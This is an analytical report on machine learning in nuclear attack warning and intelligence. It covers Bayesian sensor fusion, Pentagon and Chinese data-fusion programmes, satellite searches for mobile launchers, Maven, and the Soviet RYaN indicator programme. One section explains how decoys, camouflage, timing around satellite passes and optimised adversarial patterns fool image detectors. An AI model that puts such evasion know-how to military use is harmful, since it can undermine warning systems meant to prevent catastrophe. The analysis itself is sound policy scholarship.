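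The last steps are to assign a confidence level and send out the warning. A precise track may still be false, so the confidence level has to cover whether the event is real as well as where it is. In the regional system, the site that first detects a launch announces by voice whether there is one missile or several and names the nearest country. The Missile Warning Center then judges whether the event is real and gives recipients a worst case, along with anything it knows to be false. Sites must cancel false reports immediately. People on a voice conference can hear the cancellation and stand down, but an automated system that responds within seconds may already have acted.

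### What a second alarm adds

The rule for turning alarms into a probability comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *A* be an attack, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be alarms from two sensors. The theorem gives the chance of an attack once both alarms have sounded:

P(*A* | *s*₁, *s*₂) = P(*A*) × P(*s*₁, *s*₂ | *A*) / P(*s*₁, *s*₂)

The same formula holds for "no attack". Dividing the first by the second cancels the bottom line and leaves the odds:

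P(*A* | *s*₁, *s*₂) / P(no *A* | *s*₁, *s*₂) = [P(*A*) / P(no *A*)] × [P(*s*₁, *s*₂ | *A*) / P(*s*₁, *s*₂ | no *A*)]

If the sensors err independently, both when there is an attack and when there isn't, the chance of two alarms is the product of the separate chances. The last fraction then splits in two:

posterior odds = prior odds × *LR*₁ × *LR*₂

The prior and posterior odds are the odds of an attack before and after taking the alarms into account. *LR* is a sensor's likelihood ratio, the probability of its alarm if there is an attack divided by the probability of its alarm if there is not.

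In an invented example, the prior odds of an attack are one in a million. Each sensor detects 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 1,000 occasions when there is no attack, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is 0.99/0.001, or 990. One alarm raises the odds to 990 in a million, a chance of about 0.1 percent. A second, independent alarm multiplies the odds by 990 again, raising the chance to about 50 percent.

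Now suppose that a false alarm on one sensor brings a false alarm on the other half the time. The second alarm's likelihood ratio falls to 0.99/0.5, or about 2, and two alarms leave a chance of only about 0.2 percent. Much weaker links also do a lot of damage:

| Chance that a false alarm on one sensor brings one on the other | Chance of a real attack after two alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent sensors) | 49.5% |
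| 1% | 8.9% |
| 10% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

A weak link is also hard to measure. If an "occasion" is a ten-minute period, there are about 52,600 a year. Sensors with the 50 percent link would produce about 26 double false alarms a year, and engineers would soon notice. With the 1 percent link, they would produce one about every two years, so estimating the rate might take decades. Some shared causes, such as jamming or an unfamiliar missile, might not appear at all until a war.

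The prior, meaning the estimated chance of an attack before any alarm, matters as much as the sensors. A prior of one in a million for each ten-minute period would mean a nuclear attack about every 19 years, a rate too high for peacetime, judging by the record so far. With a prior of one in 100 million, the chance of an attack would be only 1 percent even after two independent alarms. Hayes cites figures from the 1980s showing four times as many conferences to evaluate possible threats as in the late 1970s. Only six events led to a threat assessment conference, and none was an attack.

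In a crisis, the prior probability of an attack rises. If it reached one in 1,000, a single alarm would raise it to 50 percent, and two alarms from the sensors with the 50 percent link would raise it to about 66 percent. Two false alarms that officers could safely discount on a calm day would then make an attack seem more likely than not.

If one sensor gives an alarm and the other covers the same area but reports nothing, the missing second alarm cuts the odds of an attack about a hundredfold. It is not evidence if the second sensor has failed or does not cover the area, so the fusion software must track the state of every sensor. In the regional system, sites must immediately report a change in status that they expect to last more than two minutes. If a warning required both alarms, the pair in the example would miss about 2 percent of attacks, twice as many as one sensor alone.

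### One model for both sensors

Using a single model to process infrared and radar data can give them a common source of error, which dual phenomenology is meant to prevent. For example, if developers trained the model on simulated attacks with an unrealistic launch pattern, it might wrongly detect that pattern in weak data from both sensors. The chance of a double false alarm would then depend on the model, even though the sensors rely on different physics.

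A model can also use one sensor to guide the other. After a satellite alarm, it might lower the threshold for radar echoes along the missile's expected path. This helps to find faint missiles, and conventional software can do it too. But if the lower threshold raises the radar's false-alarm rate there from 0.1 to 10 percent, the chance of an attack when both sensors raise an alarm falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. An officer who saw only "confirmed by infrared and radar" could not tell which of these chances applied.

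Adding intelligence reports to the model can also lead to counting the same evidence twice, because analysts already weigh sensor alarms against the international situation. Suppose a crisis makes an attack 100 times as likely as usual. In the example, one alarm should then mean about a 9 percent chance of attack. If the model has already raised its score because of the crisis, and an analyst raises it again for the same reason, the chance appears to be about 91 percent.

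Processing the data together still has advantages. A joint model can find a missile whose signals are slightly too weak for either sensor to report alone. It can also expose decoys, since a balloon that returns the same radar echo as a warhead may have the wrong temperature. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fusion Based Target Recognition Systems* says that, for target recognition in general, combining sensor types identifies more real targets and reduces false alarms from decoys. The laboratory uses synthetic data and scale models to supply examples that real sensors can't. This is a sensible response to the shortage of data, but a mistake in the simulation could cause a model to misinterpret both sensors in the same way.

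A joint model would need many examples of the two sensors erring together to learn how often this happens and allow for it. Even a very long archive would contain few, because the independent pair in the example would produce a double false alarm only once in a million occasions. It would be safer to keep separate software for each sensor, ideally from separate developers, and to count only the results from those two programs towards dual phenomenology. Staff could still use the joint model to decide where to look.

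### The Pentagon's request for a Synthesis Engine

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, wants software to combine sensor data and intelligence in this way. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a solicitation with a deadline of 24 September 2026, lists live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, map data and classified intelligence reports as inputs. The software would use them to continuously update a picture of space and missile threats and to attribute events to particular platforms or adversaries.

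DIU requires data to appear on a display within five seconds of arriving, with a goal of two seconds. The system would normally take in 20 to 30 megabytes a minute but would have to handle bursts of about 5 gigabytes, roughly 200 times as much. Processing data this quickly could save time that staff now spend comparing reports by hand. It would not let radar confirm an intercontinental attack any sooner, because the missiles must first rise into the radars' view.

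Each output must come with a confidence score, transparent reasoning and data provenance, meaning a record of where the information came from. Provenance can help identify shared errors by showing that two apparently separate reports came from one satellite. The confidence score is useful only if it is accurate, meaning, for example, that about nine in ten events scored at 90 percent turn out to be real. Developers can check this against test launches but not against nuclear attacks. DIU also wants documentation of the models and their training data so that the government can evaluate them. DIU gives targets for speed but not for missed attacks or false alarms.

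People would see the results on visual displays, and other machines would receive them through direct data links "to drive automated command-and-control (C2) workflows". DIU wants alerts that can support an analyst's decision, a process that a person only supervises, or a fully automated process. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presents the project as a tool for missile defence, where an automated step might mean pointing a radar or assigning an interceptor. The solicitation does not mention nuclear warning, but missile defence and nuclear warning share equipment. Hayes notes that the upgraded radars in Greenland, California and England provide tracks for missile defence as well as warning of attack.

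The solicitation is good evidence of what the buyer wants, and it includes an admission that existing tools struggle to separate closely spaced objects, track emerging threats and keep threat models current. It does not show that anyone has built such a system, that it would work, or that its output would reach NORAD's warning centres. DIU expects companies to demonstrate their products in an unclassified test environment, so even a successful demonstration would be a limited guide to performance on classified data. If a prototype succeeds, however, the Pentagon can move to production without another competition, so the system could go from request to use quickly.

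### NORAD's air-defence projects

NORAD has used machine learning on combined sensor data for several years, mainly to find aircraft, drones and cruise missiles. Its Pathfinder project began at the Defense Innovation Unit as "Air Threat Response", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021) describes software that combines military, commercial and government data into one picture. The data include raw radar returns, and Kinetica won a five-year contract worth up to $100 million to handle them, Host reports in *US Air Force contracts Kinetica for NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder data fusion effort*.

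The argument for Pathfinder was that older systems wasted most of their data. General Glen VanHerck, then NORAD's commander, said that about 98 percent of the North Warning System's radar data had gone unanalysed, according to Defense Daily. In The Watch, VanHerck used the same figure for data that agencies did not share, and Aranake reports a comment that the military processes 2 percent of everything it collects. These are three different claims, so the figure is rough at best.

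Radars also discard some data deliberately. The deputy commander of US Central Command, which used Pathfinder's algorithms to identify drones in the Middle East, explained that radars normally filter out clutter so that it doesn't confuse the operator (Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*). Restoring those returns can reveal small, slow targets, but it also brings back the birds and weather that the filter was meant to remove. In the best-known public demonstration, Pathfinder was run on recorded data from 2015 and detected a gyrocopter that the sensors had failed to identify at the time. The testers knew that the gyrocopter was there, and VanHerck gave no count of false detections in the published account, so the demonstration doesn't establish how well Pathfinder distinguishes targets from clutter.

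Pathfinder has since become Cloud-Based Command and Control (CBC2), according to the Government of Canada's *NORAD modernization project timelines*. Air Force Reserve Command says CBC2 combines more than 750 radar feeds in one display. This helps NORAD follow an aircraft from one radar's area to the next, but several radar tracks of the same object do not satisfy dual phenomenology.

Accounts of CBC2's status differ. DefenseScoop's *Air Force deploys cloud-based C2 capability to all NORAD air defense sectors* (2024) reports that the Air Force had delivered it to every sector in the United States and Canada. *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)*, from the Pentagon's testing office (DOT&E), reports that the Air Force postponed an operational assessment in the same fiscal year because of "software immaturity". The office expected to give its conclusions in a classified report in fiscal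 year 2026. Canada's timeline lists full capability in 2030 but gives no date for initial capability. The Air National Guard describes tests at the western sector in simulated and live missions.

These accounts can all be true, because delivering software to a control room is only one stage of putting it into use. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Key Space Force C2 Upgrade Still Faces Issues* reports that the Space Force approved a space-tracking system called ATLAS for operations, but testers found that it still lacked what the service needed to retire its 1980s predecessor. CBC2's AI features also seem unfinished. DefenseScoop's *ABMS* lists a request to industry for an AI "toolkit" for the system, with large language models among the technologies of interest.

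### Project Hydra and the Space Surveillance Network

Project Hydra is meant to connect the Space Force's separate ground systems. The solicitation, DIU's *Hydra*, covers all 13 of the service's Mission Deltas, units that each handle one kind of work. U.S. Space Force's *Mission Delta 4* describes one of these units, which operates the infrared satellites and ground radars for missile warning. This is Hydra's only clear connection to nuclear warning, because the solicitation doesn't name missile warning as a task.

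DIU wants live data fused automatically into a common picture, with delays of less than a second, and "operator-on-the-loop autonomous execution of plans". Under its more modest schedule, companies would deploy the network within six months, link two Deltas within twelve and link at least three within eighteen. The companies recommend which Deltas to connect, so the prototypes may never involve missile warning. DefenseScoop's *DIU, Space Force tap 3 companies for tactical C2 prototyping effort* (2026) reported on 4 December that Anduril, DRS Raft and Snowflake had won prototype awards, whose value and duration were not disclosed.

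Hydra's effect on dual phenomenology would depend on whether it only moves reports or also interprets them. A network that carries an infrared report and a radar report unchanged keeps them as independent as they were. DIU wants the data to stay in the systems that produced them, which would help preserve that independence, but it also wants a shared layer that translates and tags the data. A translation error in that layer could affect both reports.

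Anduril already connects sensors in the Space Surveillance Network, which tracks satellites and debris. SpaceNews says that the company's Lattice software uses AI to analyse and integrate the data, and that some of the network's sensors also provide early warning of ballistic missiles. On 5 May 2026 the Space Force added $100.3 million to this work to speed up the sharing of tracking data, and raised the contract's ceiling to $200 million, according to SatNews (2026). Commercial fusion software is therefore already in use close to the warning system, but the same radar can send satellite tracks through Lattice and missile reports through a separate channel.

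### China's early-warning data platform

China has described a larger-scale system. The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025), a republished South China Morning Post report, describes a "distributed early warning detection big data platform" from the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology. According to the project team, led by the engineer Li Xudong, the People's Liberation Army has tested and deployed a prototype, though the platform is still at an early stage. One Asia Times article instead described plans for a network, but a later one also described a fielded prototype.

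In a passage the newspaper quotes, the team's paper in the journal *Modern Radar* says the prototype can schedule up to 1,000 data-processing tasks across its sites. The newspaper claims that the platform can monitor 1,000 missiles at once, but one missile could require many tasks, and scheduling a task doesn't show that any sensor detected the missile. The phrase "planet-wide coverage" may also overstate what the platform can do, since software can combine data only from places where China has sensors.

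The quoted passages describe the platform as collecting finished products from existing warning systems, including launch alerts, target tracks, images and identification results. Those systems do not need an overhaul, and a modern internet protocol keeps data moving when military links are slow or unreliable. This design could preserve dual phenomenology if the infrared and radar systems analyse their data separately before the platform combines the results. The researchers also plan to train AI on the collected data. A model trained on past alerts would learn from the existing systems' outputs, including any uncorrected false alarms, and could repeat those errors when assessing new data from either sensor.

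## Finding nuclear forces in imagery and signals

Satellites and radio receivers can detect many of the movements that give strategic warning, such as launchers leaving their garrisons or submarines putting to sea. But these sensors collect far more data than analysts can examine, so software increasingly does the first search. Machine learning might help find and track missile silos, aircraft and mobile launchers, according to SIPRI. The public evidence that this works is fairly good for large fixed sites and for ships and aircraft that broadcast their positions, but much weaker for launchers whose crews are trying to hide.

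### From an image to a lead

Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky. Radar satellites send out their own pulses and build an image from the echoes, so they also work at night and through cloud. The software first divides either kind of image into small squares, or tiles. The tiles usually overlap, so that an object cut off at the edge of one appears whole in the next.

A detector scores each tile for how likely it is to contain something of interest, and a classifier then tries to identify the object. In an image with half-metre pixels, a launcher 20 m long and 3 m wide covers about 40 pixels by 6. That is enough to recognise a long vehicle, but maybe not to tell a missile launcher from a fuel tanker or a mobile crane. Radar images need their own models, because bare metal corners appear bright in them and the same vehicle can look quite different from another angle.

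The software then compares its findings with past activity. Suppose it counts the vehicles outside 200 bases once a day and alerts an analyst when a count is more than three standard deviations above that base's average. If the counts followed a bell curve, ordinary variation would cause a false alert about every four days. In practice, false alerts would probably come in bunches, because a large exercise changes the counts at many bases at once. The analyst receives a lead, which might include the location, the image, a suggested label and earlier pictures of the same place.

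Submarines in port are easier to find. A missile submarine is about 170 m long, so software can count the hulls at a pier and report when one has gone. But an empty berth doesn't show where the submarine went, or even whether it is at sea or inside a covered dock.

Software can also look for signs of a coming attack without identifying any weapon. *Raven Sentry* describes an American system in Afghanistan that used environmental factors, open-source imagery, news reports and social media posts to predict which areas insurgents might attack, so that analysts could concentrate on them. Insurgents attacked often enough for the system to learn from past examples, but nuclear-armed states do not.

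### Broadcasts and radio emissions

Most large merchant ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and most airliners use a similar system called ADS-B. Some military ships and aircraft use them too. Software can join these reports into tracks, learn the usual routes and flag departures from them. For example, a group of tanker aircraft circling in an unusual place may be waiting to refuel bombers. Military crews can turn their transmitters off, so analysts can infer little about where forces are from a lack of broadcasts.

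Radios and radars give away a position even if the crew never broadcasts one. A signal reaches two satellites at slightly different times, and the gap Δ*t* shows how much farther it travelled to one than to the other:

Δ*d* = *c*Δ*t*

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so if a signal reaches one satellite a millisecond before another, the first satellite is 300 km closer to the transmitter. That places the transmitter somewhere along a curve on the ground, and a third satellite usually narrows the curve to one location. A timing error of one microsecond changes the measured difference by 300 m, and the error on the ground can be larger if the satellites are badly placed. A classifier can then use the signal's frequency and the length and spacing of its pulses to suggest what kind of equipment sent it. An unexpected transmission from a forest might be enough reason to point an imaging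 satellite there.

### How many leads are real

A hypothetical search for 50 launchers across 100,000 km², an area about the size of South Korea, would cover 10 million square tiles, each 100 m across. A detector that found 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flagged one in every 100,000 empty tiles would produce 45 true leads and 100 false ones, so only 31 percent of its leads would be real.

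Because nearly every tile is empty, even the detector's low false-alarm rate produces many false leads. The share of leads that are real also depends on how many launchers are out. On a quiet day with five in the field, the software would find four or five of them along with the 100 false leads, so about 4 percent of leads would be real. An analyst who spent a minute on each lead could still check them all in less than two hours.

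A second sensor or a comparison with older images can remove many of the false leads. The table gives average results for a radar that recognises 90 percent of the launchers it checks, and for a comparison that discards 80 percent of false leads without discarding any launchers.

| Search | Real leads | False leads | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optical image only | 45 | 100 | 31% |
| Radar check that passes 1% of false leads | 40.5 | 1 | 98% |
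| Radar check that passes 30% of false leads | 40.5 | 30 | 57% |
| Comparison with last week's images | 45 | 20 | 69% |

The 30 percent figure may be closer to what happens in practice, because many of the optical detector's false alarms will be lorries about the size of a launcher, which can cause false alarms on radar too. The radar check also nearly doubles the number of missed launchers, from 5 to 9.5. Comparing old and new images removes sheds and abandoned vehicles from the detections, but it could also remove a launcher that was already in its hiding place when the older image was taken.

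The second look has to come quickly. At 40 km/h, a launcher could be anywhere within about 5,000 km² after an hour. That area contains 500,000 tiles, so searching it again would produce about five new false detections. After ten minutes the area is only 140 km², and a new search would produce a false detection about one time in seven. (Launchers that keep to roads have fewer places to go, which helps the searcher in both cases.)

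Continuously following a launcher avoids these repeated searches, but the tracker can confuse the launcher with a similar vehicle at a junction or under trees. If the tracker has a 95 percent chance of staying with the right vehicle each hour, it has only a 29 percent chance of staying with it for a whole day.

### What Missouri and Maven measured

In 2017 researchers at the University of Missouri tested deep learning on a search for surface-to-air missile sites across nearly 90,000 km² of south-eastern China. The software cut the search time from 60 hours to about 42 minutes, according to Fox News' *Researchers using facial recognition tech to find Chinese missile sites*. People reviewed the locations the software picked out, and the combined search matched the 90 percent accuracy of expert analysts, according to beSpacific's *AI Can Help Hunt Down Missile Sites in China*. beSpacific also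 calls the software "hundreds of times faster" than people, but the published times make it about 86 times faster. At the same rate, a search of North Korea, whose area SpaceNews gives as 120,000 km², would take just under an hour.

This is good evidence that software can save time finding fixed sites. An air-defence site can be hundreds of metres across, often with launch positions in a recognisable pattern, and it will still be there when the analyst checks. A nuclear missile launcher on the road is much smaller and has no such pattern, so the 90 percent figure does not apply to it.

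The Pentagon's Maven project also began in 2017 to apply machine learning to the drone video and satellite images that were overwhelming its analysts. Press figures from 2024 were less favourable than Missouri's. According to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training data emphasised deserts, and it did worse in other surroundings.

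If those rates applied to the hypothetical search, Maven would find 30 of the 50 launchers and the analysts would find 42, if they had time to look everywhere. But the rates are for military objects in general, and without a false-alarm rate they don't show how many of Maven's leads would be real. The weakness outside deserts matters more for nuclear warning, since forests and mountains are good places to hide launchers. Maven has probably improved since 2024, but the figures in officials' later statements cover its speed and number of users, not its accuracy.

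### Maven and machine-generated intelligence today

Maven has become two products. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, took over the image-recognition part in 2023. It uses computer vision to "detect, identify, characterize, extract, and attribute" objects in images and video, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, shows these detections alongside other intelligence on a shared display. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and users can confirm or reject the AI's labels.

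Both have spread quickly. Whitworth (2025), then director of the NGA, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users by May 2025, more than four times as many as in March 2024. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that the Maven Smart System went from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. A Pentagon official told a conference that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In March the deputy defence secretary had ordered the Pentagon to make the system a formal, permanent programme by the end of the fiscal year.

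These figures are strong evidence that Maven is used in conventional war. They don't show that it tracks nuclear launchers, though the same software could do so if the agency trained it on suitable images. They also don't show how many of the 13,000 targets were found by Maven and how many were already known to staff, who used Maven to help organise the strikes.

Whitworth also mentioned "millions of detects" a day. Checking just one million of them, at one minute each, would take more than 2,000 analysts working eight-hour days. Analysts therefore cannot check most detections, and the software's ranking determines which ones they see. In *LTG Bredenkamp Witness Statement*, his successor, Bredenkamp (2026), said the volume of data coming into the agency will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. The agency plans to leave much of the routine worldwide monitoring to commercial satellites and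 save the government's own for harder problems, and in May it was about to release a plan for becoming an "AI first organization" (Via Satellite, *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce*, 2026). The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, announced that month that it also wants AI to improve its monitoring of adversaries (NRO, 2026).

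Some of the agency's products now reach readers without any person having worked on them. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that these carry the label "machine-generated GEOINT" and a grid showing whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the product or both. Whitworth said commanders, the defence secretary and the president needed to know this so they could ask further questions.

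The label is useful, but it doesn't show how often such products are wrong, and a president is poorly placed to check a satellite image. Whitworth seemed to recognise the difficulty when he named warning as a task in which a model may need to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". By then his agency had approved two AI models under a new accreditation scheme meant to test their reliability. The agency has not released the label's full text, so outsiders can't tell whether any warning product goes out without that second check.

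### Chinese firms that track American forces

In 2026 several Chinese companies advertised that they could track American forces with AI and open data. MizarVision, a Hangzhou company, published images and counts of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and tracked two aircraft carriers to the Middle East before the war with Iran, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. The company seems to combine Chinese and Western satellite images with AIS and ADS-B signals. Another Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology, said it had located more than 100 American warships and dozens of aircraft within a few days. It also claimed to have tracked B-52 bombers near Venezuela, and it released and later deleted what it said was a recording of communications between two B-2 stealth bombers over Iran.

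Current software can easily count aircraft on an open runway or follow a carrier that commercial satellites can photograph. The claim about the B-2s is much less believable. American officials and former intelligence analysts told the newspaper that they doubted Chinese firms could penetrate the communications of stealth aircraft. Analysts also pointed out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president surprised Beijing, although MizarVision says it had tracked the build-up for months. Both could be true, since imagery can show forces gathering but not what their government has decided to do with them, which limits its use for strategic warning.

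MizarVision has also used these methods on Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state and a Chinese partner. Its software processed an image of a new hangar at Nur Khan air base, and the company's assessment named the types of fighter the hangar could hold (IANS's *Chinese AI firm exposes Pakistani defence installations and assets* (2026)). The hangar can be measured from the image, but the aircraft types are inferred from its size and from what Pakistan flies.

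Training a model to spot military objects in satellite images doesn't take much computing power. Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, did it with just 16 Nvidia A800 chips, according to *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI* (Shilov, 2026). Shilov also reports that Iran used a satellite from the company to target American bases. But the available records don't establish that Iran used the model for this, according to *Nvidia Chips Trained AI for Chinese Satellite Imagery* (The Defiant, 2026).

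Chinese researchers are also trying to automate more of the analyst's work. They describe a system in which an AI "brain" directs image-analysis tools, and say it saves time and overcomes obstacles without human help (Kong (2026), in *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*). In such a system, an error in one step could affect every later step before an analyst saw the result.

### Hiding from the search

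States have good reason to hide mobile launchers, because an enemy that can find a second-strike force may be able to destroy it. Decoys are one of the simplest ways to do this. If the 50 launchers in the invented search had 50 convincing decoys among them, the detector would flag about 45 of each, and the share of real leads would fall from 31 to 24 percent. Even if better software removed every lorry and shed from the list, the analyst would still have as many decoys as launchers. A cheap inflatable may look like a launcher in an optical satellite image, but a decoy needs metal to resemble one on radar and a warm engine to resemble one in infrared.

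Camouflage instead makes launchers harder to detect. If nets cut the detection rate from 90 to 50 percent, the search would find 25 launchers among the same 100 false leads. Crews can also predict when most satellites will pass overhead, and hide until they have gone. With 90 minutes between passes, a launcher driving at 40 km/h can travel 60 km unseen. Larger satellite constellations shorten those gaps, which probably threatens mobile launchers more than a better classifier would.

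Imaging satellites cannot see launchers inside tunnels. FAS's *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* describes tunnels at Jilantai in Inner Mongolia, where crews practise with road-mobile launchers, and suggests that China may have built them to conceal launch units or loading. At the false-alarm rate in the invented search, a scan of the whole site, which covers nearly 2,090 km², would produce only about two false leads, so software could easily monitor it. But the software could not detect a launcher in a tunnel, and analysts would have to watch the entrances until it came out.

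An adversary can also design a pattern to fool a particular detector. With a copy of the detector, or a similar one, it can calculate how each change to the pattern alters the detector's score, then adjust the pattern until the score falls below the threshold. Researchers have used printed patterns on and around cars to hide them from detectors in aerial images. This is harder against a satellite because a roof 3 m wide covers only about six half-metre pixels, so fine detail blurs away. Paint also has little effect on radar. A human analyst would probably still recognise a launcher with a strange pattern on its roof, but the software might never send that image to an analyst.

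Creating false leads may be easier than hiding real ones. A thousand cheap objects that trigger the detector would leave 45 real leads among 1,145, or about 4 percent. Ships can broadcast false AIS positions to similar effect. In a crisis, false leads could backfire on the country that creates them. If the other side's software classified deployed decoys as real launchers leaving their garrisons, its analysts might raise their estimate of the chance of attack, and would then be more likely to believe a false radar alarm.

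Hiding also has drawbacks. Keeping launchers in tunnels limits where they could be, and radio silence makes crews harder for their own commanders to reach.

### The race over secret nuclear programmes

Analysts can use similar methods to look for nuclear weapons programmes before any weapon exists. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. They expect AI to help both sides. Language models could replace some of the expertise that a secret programme needs, while image analysis, thermal satellites and searches of trade records could help expose it.

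Their model subtracts the world's ability to detect a programme, *D*, from a state's ability to conceal one, *P*:

*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*)

*RAI*, the Relative Advantage Index, is negative when the detectors have the advantage and positive when the state hiding a programme does. Allison and Herzog start *D* at 50 and *P* at 20, so the index begins at −30. They chose these values to reflect a consensus that detectors are now ahead, and they present the model as a way to organise the problem, not as a forecast.

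*P* follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, because companies have commercial reasons to keep improving general-purpose AI. *D* rises in steps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, as they did when inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991. The range of plausible outcomes therefore widens over time, and Allison and Herzog conclude that detection may no longer be enough unless governments also control the technologies that make concealment easier.

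That conclusion depends heavily on how fast *P* grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that it levels off at 100:

*P*(*t*) = 100 / (1 + 4*e*^(−*rt*))

With a growth rate *r* of 0.5 a year, *P* passes 50 after about 2.8 years. At half that rate, it takes 5.5 years. If detection jumped from 50 to 65 before the faster curve caught up, the detectors would keep their lead for only about another 15 months. Nobody has measured *r*. Allison and Herzog acknowledge Montgomery's argument that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes, but reply that general-purpose AI is so widespread that most states will already have people who can use it.

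The assumption that detection improves only in steps also looks too pessimistic for imagery, because commercial satellite companies, which NGA now relies on for routine monitoring, have their own reasons to keep improving. The assumption is more reasonable for methods such as international inspections, which need governments to agree. Better image analysis would help little in detecting the final stage of building a weapon, which Allison and Herzog note can take place in small laboratories. Outside monitors still have the best chance of noticing uranium enrichment and plutonium reprocessing, which need larger plants or give off detectable emissions.

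## Computer-written intelligence assessments

A satellite image can show that a missile launcher has left its garrison, but not whether its crew is training, hiding from an attack it expects or preparing to launch one. Analysts judge intentions by combining many reports, and have used software in that work since at least the 1970s. Judging an intention is harder than detecting an object because no second sensor can confirm the judgment. The leaders may not have decided yet, or may change their minds after analysts have judged their intentions correctly. Developers therefore have few confirmed examples for training or testing their software.

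### The KGB's list of warning signs

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a closed meeting of its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence would watch for it together in a programme called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". According to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a CIA history of the period, KGB stations abroad received their first instructions that November.

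The KGB eventually listed 292 indicators, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*. Some entries in the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) would be strong evidence of such preparations, such as crews taking nuclear weapons out of storage and fitting them to aircraft that were not on alert. Others happen in any busy government, such as a full car park at the White House, officials working on Sundays, cancelled trips or a former president arriving in Washington. If each of the 292 indicators appeared by chance in one month out of twenty, about 15 would appear in an ordinary month.

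KGB officers recognised part of this problem. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that Major General Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, warned his East German colleagues not to let the large number of indicators deceive them. About a third of the West's nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real surprise attack might not produce every sign on the list. He wanted agents to obtain the attack decision or the plans, and to rely on the indicators only if they could not.

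### A score for the balance of power

In 1979, the KGB also began running a computer model that compared Soviet and American power. The fullest public description is in the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret American review that the government partly declassified in 2015. The model had 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, economic and political factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data.

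The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. The model's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike at 60, preferred 70, and considered anything below 40 dangerously weak. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45.

KGB analysts could treat this score as a warning only by assuming that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. The board thought an accurate model would have shown that the Soviet Union was highly vulnerable. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their planners wanted. So the model could have measured the balance correctly while its users drew a false conclusion about American intentions. More data on factories or missiles would not have corrected that conclusion, because the mistake was in the assumption about when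 the United States might attack.

The model's effect on the Soviet leaders in the Politburo is uncertain. The KGB reportedly sent them the model's results once a month, and the board suspected that leaders who had trained as engineers would find a numerical score persuasive. But the board found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores.

Historians also disagree about RYaN's part in the crisis of November 1983, when NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet-side documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that fear of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff that autumn. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, argues that the usual account that RYaN was central to the crisis is probably wrong. East German records give this view some support. In the Stasi's *About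 the Talks with Comrade V A Kryuchkov* (1983), dated 7 November, the head of KGB foreign intelligence said that nobody had yet made any central decisions about the problem. The KGB did not set up a special RYaN division until July 1984. The fear was probably real, but in 1983 RYaN may have been more a result of it than a cause.

### How reports can confirm a fear

A programme that looks only for signs of attack can make an attack seem likely even when most of the signs are missing. Suppose there are ten independent signs, and each appears in 20 percent of ordinary weeks and 60 percent of weeks before an attack. Seeing one triples the odds of an attack, and not seeing it halves them. In a typical ordinary week, two signs appear and eight do not, so the odds should change by

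3² × 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.035

That makes an attack about 28 times less likely than it seemed before. If officers report only the two signs they saw, headquarters will instead multiply the odds of an attack by nine.

RYaN had other features that could have reinforced the fear behind it. Wolf's note recommends analysing stolen Western documents "from the RYAN perspective", which would encourage readers to find preparations for war in ambiguous plans. The new division would also receive reports only after other staff had removed anything that could identify the source. This protected agents but made it harder to notice that two reports came from the same person.

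Some of the KGB's indicators, such as an increase in anti-Soviet propaganda and press statements about Soviet aggressiveness, could be responses to Soviet behaviour. If Soviet forces raised their readiness out of fear, Western newspapers might well describe this as aggressive, and the KGB would then count the articles as further signs of attack. American agencies may also have added to the problem. The FBI told the advisory board that some double agents had passed on military material that could be read as evidence of plans for a pre-emptive attack.

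### From source documents to a finished report

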